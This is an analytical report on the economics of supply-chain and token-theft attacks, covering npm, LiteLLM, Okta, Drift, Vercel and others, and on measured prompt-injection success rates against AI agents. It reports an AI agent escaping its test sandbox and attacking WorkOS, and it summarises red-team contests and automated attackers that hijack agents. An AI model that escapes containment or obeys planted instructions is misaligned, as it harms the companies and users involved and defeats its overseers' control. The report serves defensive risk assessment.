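Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm, the biggest one for JavaScript. On 8 September 2025, an attacker who had phished an npm maintainer published malicious versions of 18 packages, including two small utilities called chalk and debug. Cycode's *npm debug / chalk supply-chain attack* (2025) puts the 18 packages' combined downloads at over two billion a week. The malicious code ran in web browsers, where it looked for cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipient's address with one of the attacker's.

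The npm attack earned very little. LWN (2025), a news site for Linux developers, quoted an estimate of about five cents in one cryptocurrency and $20 in another. CoinGlass' *Largest npm attack in crypto history stole less than $50* reports that Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, put the total at under $50. One LWN reader objected that the first estimate came from a pro-cryptocurrency site that had not explained its method, and Security Alliance had identified only one of the attacker's addresses. Even if the true total were a hundred times Security Alliance's figure, it would be under $5,000.

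The weekly download count greatly overstates the attack's reach. Harel (2025), in *npm Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attack was discovered about two hours after the first malicious release. At two billion downloads a week, that is enough time for around 24 million downloads. Many of those would have been older versions, because many projects pin their dependencies, so they keep loading one exact version until someone changes it. The reach was still large, as AWS cites a finding by the security company Wiz that the malicious code got into roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

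Most of those copies ended up where they could not make the attacker money. To earn anything, the attacker needed a website to include one of the packages in the code it sends to browsers, and to publish a new build during those two hours. A visitor then had to make a cryptocurrency payment on that site and overlook the changed address. Each of these events was unlikely, and the attacker needed all of them. On developers' computers and build servers there were no payments to redirect, although such machines often hold passwords and keys. Security Alliance pointed out that the attacker could have had "unfettered access to millions of developer workstations".

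A later attack did seek that access. In March 2026 someone tricked a maintainer of axios, another very popular npm package, and released versions that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean state group, and AWS links the same group to chalk and debug with medium confidence. AWS also found a small attack from March 2025, apparently a rehearsal, in which the group used a package to download further malware. If the attribution is right, the group knew how to gain access before it earned $50 from chalk and debug, and chose to redirect payments there instead.

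### Stealing credentials to reach the next victim

A week after the attack on chalk and debug, a worm called Shai-Hulud, a type of malware that spreads by itself, began moving through npm. It searched each developer's machine for credentials, and if it found a token for publishing packages, it added itself to that developer's other packages. Anyone who installed those could spread it further. CISA counted over 500 compromised packages in the first wave. The attacker pays to start such a worm, which then spreads using the victims' credentials and computers. It keeps growing as long as each infected developer passes it on to more than one other on average.

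The worm's spread did not guarantee its creators a profit, because it posted many of the credentials it stole on public GitHub pages, where any other criminal could take them. This matches the situation in Florêncio and Herley's model where many attackers share the same few easy accounts. Trust Wallet, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, said that a second wave of the worm in November 2025 had probably exposed the keys for publishing its browser extension. In December, thieves released a malicious version of the extension and took about $8.5 million from its users. It isn't clear whether they also wrote the worm.

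Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, links Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, a data-extortion group that worked in a similar cycle. Its members broke into a programming tool, stole credentials from the developers who used it, and used them to break into the tools those developers maintained. In March 2026 they broke into Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. Companies run Trivy inside their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish their software, so it often runs in the same place as the passwords for releasing that software.

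Aqua Security (2026), which makes Trivy, traced the attack to an earlier credential theft that it had not fully contained. The blogger Robert's timeline dates that theft to late February and says the company replaced its credentials on 1 March. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), they also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines, so projects that specified an older version by its label got the malicious one too. The main attack lasted about three hours, but malicious copies on Docker Hub, another distribution site, remained a danger until 23 March, according to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

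### LiteLLM, a store of keys to AI models

LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. It is a gateway that a company's applications and agents use to send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so it holds a key for each provider. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts its downloads at over 95 million a month.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, where they stayed up for about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, identifies three weaknesses in the company's pipeline. It loaded the newest version of the Trivy scanner automatically, it kept long-lived publishing credentials where any step could read them, and all its steps shared one environment. A scanner that only needed to read code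 could therefore get the credentials for publishing releases. A user discovered the attack by luck. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory, and he looked for the cause.

Most of the enormous haul that headlines credited to those 40 minutes had come earlier. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reconstructed potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and found that 95% of them were exposed before the window opened, during a five-day collection run that began on the day of the Trivy release. The security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were data dumps from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*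 reports this alongside another company's estimate of 434,000 exposed pipelines. The two numbers are so close that the second is probably a count of files, and one pipeline can produce many files.

TeamPCP's earnings are far less clear than the scale of its thefts. Australian police arrested two alleged members in August. They estimated that the group stole over 500,000 credentials from more than 1,000 organisations and that the clean-up cost was possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. Information Age's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* (2026) reports that a US indictment alleges victims paid ransoms to keep stolen data private. One man is charged with dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, one of eight offences listed in Martin's *Australia charges two men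 for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026). That amount is the threshold for the offence, not an estimate of income. The victims may well have lost many times what the group earned, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline, but in October an attacker achieved the same result by a different route. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to the company's own platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform.

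The agents there wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub, using an OAuth token held by the platform. Somebody had given the platform the GitHub organisation owner's token without narrowing its scope, so a tool that only needed to propose changes could alter every repository the company had. The attacker used the token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and searched other internal systems mainly for keys to AI models. Releases normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to get fixes out faster, so the attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

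The malicious version went out on 21 October and stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed it, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the malware took cloud logins and saved browser passwords, as well as the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

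These keys are easier to turn into money than most stolen data. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the release, to see which AI models each account could use. Running models on stolen accounts, known as LLMjacking, leaves the owner with the bill. It needs no money mules because there is no bank transfer to reverse. However, the 49,000 downloads include automated ones, and by late October no organisation had confirmed a breach.

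Attackers can sometimes steal credentials without compromising a supplier. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten, some 290, accepted a default master key or required no key, so anyone who found them by scanning could get the credentials they stored.

### What carries over to AI agents

Like other software, agents depend on shared components, so one compromised gateway or MCP server may reach thousands of agents. Using fewer components reduces this risk. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and of a PyPI package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of loading the package.

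Automatic updates are a risk for agents too. In March, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pins its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Most of the bad releases on npm and PyPI described here were discovered within hours, so a delay of a few days would have avoided them. But somebody has to install a release first and notice the problem, and the delay also holds back security fixes. A few days' delay would not have helped against SolarWinds, which went unnoticed for nine months.

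Agents that write code give attackers a new way to get malicious packages installed. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and AWS describes attackers who register the invented names and wait for someone to install them. An agent with permission to install software may install an unfamiliar package that a developer might have checked first, and other agents running the same model may invent the same name.

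Credential theft is the best parallel to attacks on agents. Redirecting payments worked only where someone was making them, but a credential stealer earns something on almost any machine that holds keys. An agent with five connections holds at least five working keys. LiteLLM's agent platform had only one key that mattered, and it gave access to the whole company.

Planted instructions differ from these attacks. A malicious package runs the same code on every machine that loads it, so it succeeds on close to 100% of installations unless security software blocks it, while a planted instruction's success depends on how each model reacts. Malware also brings its own way to send stolen data out, which a planted instruction lacks. But Clop and the SolarWinds intruders needed long preparation to break into a supplier, and sending an email takes minutes. A registry can also withdraw a bad package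 for everyone at once, but nobody can recall a poisoned message from thousands of separate mailboxes unless one provider runs them all.

Agents may also weaken the old limit on exploitation. The SolarWinds intruders followed up 0.6% of their installations, partly because each one took skilled labour, and a hijacked agent can do some of the work of searching a network itself. Even if the intruders had handled ten times as many networks, they would have left over 16,000 installations unused. Clop, by contrast, already had the data, but most victims refused to pay, so faster searching would have helped only where it found something more damaging.

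### The attacks nobody hears about

Famous attacks are a poor sample of all attacks. MOVEit is well known because it worked, and an attacker who judged by it alone would greatly overestimate the likely return. Suppose a similar project costs $1 million and earns $75 million if it succeeds. If only one in 100 succeeds, the average return is $750,000, and attackers lose an average of $250,000 per project. No one knows the real success rate, because failed attacks leave little trace. AWS discovered the North Korean group's rehearsal more than a year after it happened, and only because an internet address from the axios attack led back to it. AWS also found more than 150,000 malicious packages in a single token-farming scheme, which few people outside the field have heard of despite its size.

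Some successes are missing from the record too. A slow login exposed XZ Utils and a programming error exposed the March version of LiteLLM. A more careful attacker might have avoided either mistake and gone unnoticed. Spies in particular have good reason to stay hidden and no ransom to demand. Unreported failures make supply-chain attacks look more profitable than they are, while undetected break-ins have the opposite effect, so these cases can't supply an average return. They are better evidence of what limits attackers after they get in: labour at SolarWinds, victims' refusal to pay at Kaseya and MOVEit, and a badly chosen target in the chalk and debug attack.

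## Attacks on single sign-on and stored access tokens

The SolarWinds intruders soon stole the keys that some of their victims used to approve logins. With a victim's key, they could read its cloud email as any employee they chose, and they no longer needed SolarWinds' software. A company that issues logins, or stores tokens for other companies' systems, is therefore a more useful target than most. Many vendors of AI agents now store such tokens.

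### One login for twenty applications

An employee who uses 20 applications without single sign-on has 20 passwords, and probably reuses some of them. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of getting any particular one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%.

Single sign-on replaces the 20 passwords with one login that the company can protect properly and switch off when the employee leaves. If that brings the chance of theft down to 0.5%, the average number of applications lost each year falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Successful thefts become rarer, but each is worth more because the one login opens every application. An attacker who needed both the mailbox and the payment system used to have a 0.04% chance of stealing both passwords, and now has a 0.5% chance of getting into both.

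When the employee opens an application, it sends her browser to the identity provider, which checks her password and usually asks for a second proof, such as a code from her phone. The provider then writes a short message stating who she is and signs it with a private key. The application checks the signature and lets her in. Many companies use a standard called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) for these messages. The application never receives her password and so can't leak it, but it accepts any current message with a valid signature, even if nobody checked a password.

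### Forging a login

Anyone who copies the private key can write these messages without a password or a second proof of identity. The security company CyberArk described this technique in 2017 and called it Golden SAML. Resetting passwords doesn't stop it, so the victim has to replace the key.

The SolarWinds intruders took such keys from their victims' own login servers. They first needed administrator control of the server, and each key worked for only one organisation. Golden SAML therefore let them reach more of a victim's data and stay longer, but it didn't bring them new victims.

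In 2023 Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to the Chinese state, had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign logins for consumer email accounts. The key also worked on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, because of a flaw in how that service checked signatures. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the key and the flaw together could give access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

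Storm-0558 used forged logins against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. That is a tiny fraction of what it could have read. A spy wants particular mailboxes, and each additional forged login raises the chance of detection.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert its staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The group had used a consumer key that Microsoft meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year, after a manual replacement led to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key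 but still didn't know nine months after the discovery. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, which ended the group's access to all the victims' mailboxes at once. The group almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. They were worth as much to it as before, but it now had to deceive someone to get into each one.

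### Okta's support desk

Intruders have twice reached Okta's customers through its support operation, without breaking the login system. In January 2022 the Lapsus$ gang took control of a support engineer's computer at Sitel, an Okta contractor. Okta first warned that up to 366 customers might be affected, but its final investigation found that the gang had control for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts.

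In autumn 2023, an intruder entered Okta's support system with a login that an employee had apparently saved in a personal Google account. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser traffic to this system so that Okta could diagnose faults. Some recordings contained session tokens, which a browser presents to show that its user has already logged in. The intruder took files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from those files to get into the Okta accounts of five. On 2 October, one of the five, the security company BeyondTrust, reported a suspicious login. Okta shut the intruder out 15 days later.

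Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was another of the five. It failed to replace four of the stolen credentials, and in November intruders used them to reach its internal wiki and source code. A support system like Okta's collects secrets by accident, and companies seldom guard it as well as the systems those secrets give access to.

### Snowflake and the missing second step

In 2024, thieves copied data from more than 165 organisations that used Snowflake, a service that stores and analyses large collections of data for other companies. They used passwords stolen by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer, and did not break into Snowflake itself. The security news site CyberScoop reported that they targeted accounts without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and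 that some of the passwords were several years old. Snowflake and the incident-response firm Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts involved had previously had credentials exposed, according to TechTarget.

These customers still had separate passwords for separate services. If they had required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication for Snowflake, attackers could not have logged in with only a password stolen years earlier.

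Court documents give unusually good figures for the proceeds. The Record reports about $2.5 million in ransoms, $495,000 from selling data, and some $9.5 million in losses to the victim companies. Across 165 organisations, the thieves earned an average of about $18,000 from each, and each lost about $58,000. Most of the ransom money probably came from a few large companies, so the average earnings are unlikely to be typical. The losses also exclude harm to the people whose records the thieves took.

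The profit formula also leaves out the risk of prison. Police arrested Connor Moucka, a Canadian, only six months after the breaches began, and he has pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, according to the Justice Department. In a related case, a US soldier who stole call records of more than 100 million AT&T customers was sentenced to 70 months in prison and must pay nearly $300,000 in restitution, according to Krebs on Security (2026). For a criminal whom the police can reach, losing a few years of freedom may outweigh everything else in the calculation.

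### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and possible buyers. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Companies often connect Drift to the customer records they keep in Salesforce, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for many businesses.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets there. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

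Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from customers to 8–18 August. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes two of these Google analysts. Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Austin Larsen said that over 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the intruder had written a program to automate the data theft.

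If all 700 organisations lost data, the intruder stole from about 64 a day. The SolarWinds intruders exploited around 109 organisations in nine months, and had to learn a different network each time. Salesforce accepts the same kinds of request for every customer, so a program that works on one customer's records works on the next. Even if the months of preparation for the Salesforce thefts cost $50,000, that comes to about $71 per organisation.

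The figure of 700 is somewhat uncertain. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed by September that they were affected. But companies don't have to announce every loss of business contacts, and Google was in a better position to count than outsiders were.

In an account of its own case, Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several hours on the 14th finding out how many records there were, how the support staff worked and how many requests the system would allow. Nearly two days later, the intruder checked the size of the data again, and on the 17th copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the job. So not all the work was automatic, at least at a company with as many customers as Cloudflare.

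Support cases mostly contain names, phone numbers and complaints, which sell for little. The intruder wanted the credentials that people had pasted into the cases. Larsen and colleagues saw the intruder search the stolen data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Cloudflare searched the records stolen from it and found 104 working tokens for its services. It replaced them and saw no sign of misuse. Three days before entering Cloudflare's records, the intruder had tried a Cloudflare customer's token, which was invalid and may have come from another Drift victim.

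The scope of the tokens limited some of the damage. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder accessed very few accounts and could have reached only mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift. The Salesforce tokens gave broader access. A chatbot needs to look up contacts and record conversations, but it is hard to see why it would need to export all of a company's support cases.

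On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and the thefts stopped. Cloudflare didn't hear about the attack until the 23rd, 11 days after the intruder's first login. Some customers had connected Drift to other applications with fixed keys that Salesloft could not cancel centrally, so each customer had to cancel them in the other application. Nobody tried to trick the chatbot, and Salesloft would have been just as attractive a target if Drift had contained no AI.

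### Gainsight, and what the stolen keys were for

In late August, Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had not seen anyone use the credentials found in the Drift data. In November 2025, however, Salesforce detected unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, which sells software for keeping customers happy, and revoked the applications' tokens. Google counted more than 200 Salesforce systems that the intruders might have entered. Gainsight said it knew of only a handful of customers whose data the intruders had taken.

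Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, told reporters that it used credentials from that theft to get into Gainsight. This is a criminal group's account of its own success, but it fits what the Drift intruder was searching for. Most of Drift's 700 customers did not provide a way into other companies, but Gainsight stored tokens for 200 of its own customers, which was enough to start another round of thefts. Revoking Drift's tokens in August could not prevent this because the intruder already had copies of the data.

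Nobody has published what the Drift or Gainsight thieves earned. A screenshot in Unit 42's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* shows that a related group demanded $989.45 million from Salesforce in October 2025 for roughly a billion records, or about a dollar per record. Salesforce said it would not pay, and it is unclear whether any of the records came through Drift.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies and maintains Next.js, a popular tool for building them. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its customers' secrets through Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents, even though Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

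Context.ai wrote in its *Security Update* (2026) that in June 2025 it released an office suite in which AI agents built documents and presentations and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" on the consent screen. Vercel's settings let a single employee give an outside company such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

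An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud environment in March 2026. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it believed was affected and shut the office suite down. It did not realise that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens until Vercel contacted it in April.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the breach to February, when a Context.ai employee looking for Roblox cheats downloaded an infostealer. It took the employee's Google login and keys to several of Context.ai's tools. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the intruder got in this way, since this was the only such infection on record for Context.ai. Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in this account because it sells this kind of data, and it points out that it had the stolen credentials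 for over a month before the news broke. Context.ai has not confirmed the account.

The intruder used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then got into the employee's Vercel account and from there reached Vercel's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). Vercel hasn't published every step. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the intruder may have moved from the Google account to the internal systems through single sign-on, passwords found in email or files, or another connected application.

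Inside, the intruder looked for environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Customers use them for database passwords, payment keys and keys to AI models. Vercel let customers mark each variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back.

| | Not marked "sensitive" | Marked "sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Setting for a new variable | Default | Customer had to choose it |
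| Value visible after saving | Yes | No |
| Intruder could read it | Yes | Apparently not |

Trend Micro reports that Vercel left the unmarked variables unencrypted. But SANS, a security training organisation, quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that the company encrypts all of them in storage. His account matches Vercel's bulletin, which describes the intruder decrypting the values. Whether the variables were encrypted made no difference to customers, because the intruder had reached systems that could decrypt them.

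Vercel said that the theft affected a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of additional accounts. Each affected customer may have lost many keys, since Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables. One customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, OpenAI had warned him about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. This single report suggests that some of the keys were already circulating. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others checked the packages that Vercel publishes and found that nobody had tampered with them. A poisoned version of Next.js would have been worth far more to the attacker than the variables.

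On 19 April, somebody using the ShinyHunters name posted on a criminal forum, offering to sell what they claimed were Vercel's source code, databases and access keys for $2 million. The asking price is weak evidence of what the data were worth. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* (2026) reports that the group denied any role and that the listing later disappeared. In CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, Larsen calls the seller a likely imposter. Vercel never confirmed that the seller had the data, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid.

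Rauch strongly suspected that AI had helped the intruders, because they moved so fast and understood Vercel's systems so well. He may be right, though a skilled person with good scripts can also move fast.

Several ordinary precautions would have broken this attack chain, but no single party controlled them all. Context.ai could have replaced the infected employee's credentials. The Vercel employee could have granted fewer permissions, and Vercel could have required an administrator to approve outside applications. Vercel's customers, whose keys were at stake, could only mark their variables as sensitive, and few of them can have known that Context.ai existed.

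### WorkOS and the intruder who wanted nothing

WorkOS sells single sign-on and other login features to software companies. On 30 October 2026, its staff discovered an outsider had been copying records from an internal tool used by its sales teams. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributed the activity to an AI-assisted attack framework and described it as one of a growing number of intrusions by criminals and spies using similar software.

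Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gave a different explanation. It reports that a security researcher was testing an AI agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped from its isolated test environment and attacked WorkOS, which the researcher did not intend. The researcher came forward after reading the first announcement, handed over technical evidence and confirmed deleting the data. An independent forensics firm matched the evidence to WorkOS's logs.

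The agent got in without stealing a token or forging a login, because WorkOS had mistakenly left the tool open to the internet and the tool accepted a predictable credential that developers used for testing. The agent first gained access on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October, with no limit on how fast it could send requests. An employee noticed only after the copying had ended, when one of the connected systems showed unusually heavy use.

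The tool combined data from the sales database, the support system and customer conversations, much as an office assistant does, so one weak credential gave access to all three. The agent got business contacts, account histories and call summaries. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached the login services that customers depend on.

This intruder had nothing to gain, and the researcher put no effort into choosing WorkOS as a target. The company still had to pay investigators, notify its customers and rebuild access to its internal tools. If agents can find and exploit such a weakness by accident, a company can no longer assume it is too obscure or too unprofitable to attack.

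### How far agent vendors resemble identity providers

Identity providers and agent vendors both connect to many other services. A stolen session or token from either usually works without a second authentication factor, because the user already supplied it when logging in or approving the connection. The cases differ in how much of the available access the intruders used.

| Break-in | What the intruder had | Within reach | Known use |
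|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2022 | Support engineer's computer | Up to 366 customers | 2 customers |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Signing key | Nearly all Exchange Online accounts | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts |
| Okta, 2023 | Support files | 134 customers | 5 customers |
| Drift, 2025 | Stored tokens | Over 700 organisations | Hundreds of organisations |
| Gainsight, 2025 | Stored tokens | Over 200 Salesforce systems | Unclear |
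| Context.ai, 2026 | Stored tokens | Hundreds of users | Vercel |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the intruders had different aims. But the Drift case suggests why a store of tokens suits an attacker who wants to steal data quickly. A forged login opens an application's front page, and a person then has to look around, whereas Drift's tokens gave direct access to records in a standard format that a program could copy.

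Security specialists reduce the chance of a break-in, probably by a lot, but there is little reason to think that they always notice one sooner. The usual argument for trusting an identity provider is that security is its whole business. It has specialists on duty at all hours, and large customers inspect it before they sign, which a start-up with a handful of engineers can't match. Microsoft, with one of the largest security staffs in the world, left an old key in service and learned of the theft from a customer. Okta's first warnings in 2023 also came from customers. Context.ai, a start-up, noticed the intrusion into its own cloud itself, though it misjudged what the intruder had taken.

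Identity providers and agent vendors also differ in what they have to store, and this difference is harder to remove. An identity provider can keep its signing key in a hardware module that signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder might misuse the module while inside but couldn't take the key away. An agent vendor has to present each customer's token to Google or Salesforce whenever the agent acts, often while the user is asleep. Some part of the vendor's systems must therefore be able to read the tokens, and an intruder who controls that part can read them too.

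Companies also tend to have more agent vendors than identity providers. A company normally picks one identity provider after months of discussion, but any employee can connect an agent in a minute. Suppose employees have connected ten agent vendors, each with a 2% chance a year of losing its tokens. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The company adopted single sign-on to avoid this accumulation of risk across vendors, which connected agents reintroduce. The tokens often keep working after a password change, and the company may not know who holds them. Trend Micro recommends treating every application with such a token as a supplier, which means reviewing it before approval and periodically afterwards.

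A token stolen from an agent vendor usually gives an intruder less access than an identity provider's signing key. The signing key lets an intruder enter any application that trusts the provider, while the Drift intruder could read only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Most of this difference disappears when a user grants "Allow All" permissions.

The comparison between identity providers and AI agents fails completely on how they handle text from strangers. An identity provider receives a name and some proofs in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks them, so no choice of wording will get the wrong person in. Attackers can persuade help desk staff, though, and they do call help desks pretending to be employees who have lost their phones. But each call takes a person's time, and the next help desk may ask different questions.

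An agent reads whatever people send it, so an attacker can try to hijack it with a message. Any visitor to Cloudflare's website could write to its Drift chatbot, which had a token for Cloudflare's support records. The thieves had no reason to try manipulating the chatbot, because the vendor's store gave them every customer's tokens at once. If vendors secured their token stores properly, attackers would have to hijack agents one customer at a time, and would profit only if enough of those attempts worked.

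## Experiments on how often agents are hijacked and at what cost

The profit formula requires a success rate, and the office-assistant example assumed that 0.1% of attempts work. Researchers have measured the rate in public contests, and some AI companies now publish their own measurements when they release a model. The results vary enormously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attacks on a slightly older model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 0.18% of attempts in one test and 91% in another. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

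### Public contests

In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 839 people tried to hijack an email assistant by sending it emails. To win, an email had to get past a detector and make the assistant send a message with the right details. The participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts, and 25,323 of those prompts (about 12%) got the assistant to use its sending tool.

That 12% includes messages with the wrong details and attacks that the detector caught, so complete successes were rarer. But some entrants sent harmless emails to study the defences, which lowers the percentage.

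Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a broader contest with agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also found that leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and often broke their own policies.

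The contests also give a rough idea of what it costs to develop an attack. Gray Swan's entrants made almost 600 attempts each and needed about 31 for every success. If an attempt takes two minutes and the attacker's time is worth $30 an hour, a working attack costs about $31 on average, $12 against the weakest model and $200 against the strongest. Even if the true average is ten times higher, it is well below the $5,000 allowed for preparation in the office-assistant example, though a real attacker also has to build a copy of the target to practise on.

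How much an attacker gains from that work depends on whether the attack also works on other models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that beat Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, but failed on every closed model they tried. An attack developed on a free model therefore may not work on a commercial one. But Gray Swan also collected about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models, enough to build a standard test. So Herley's argument that variety protects a population holds only partly for AI agents.

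### Rates for models released in 2026

AI companies report safety test results in a system card published with each major model. Anthropic and OpenAI used Gray Swan's collection of transferable attacks, which are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
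|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

The two GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic. Small differences between the companies' figures mean little because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, Anthropic tested without its specific protections against prompt injection, and the two sets of attacks differed slightly. In Anthropic's comparison, most of the other companies' models were hijacked between 24% and 53% of the time after 15 attempts.

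In OpenAI's own test, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so part of the improvement may come from training against it.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes running each attack on many conversations that the attacker has never seen. The attack has to extract private information whatever the conversation contains, which is harder than provoking any kind of bad behaviour. In one of Google's methods, the attacking program uses a score from the target to improve the attack's wording, an advantage that few real attackers would have.

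A fixed collection of attacks also doesn't reflect how real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. Anthropic therefore used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% succeeded against Fable 5.1. A stronger version of Shade, with longer and more varied training, succeeded 56.87% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. None of these figures includes the effect of Anthropic's extra protections.

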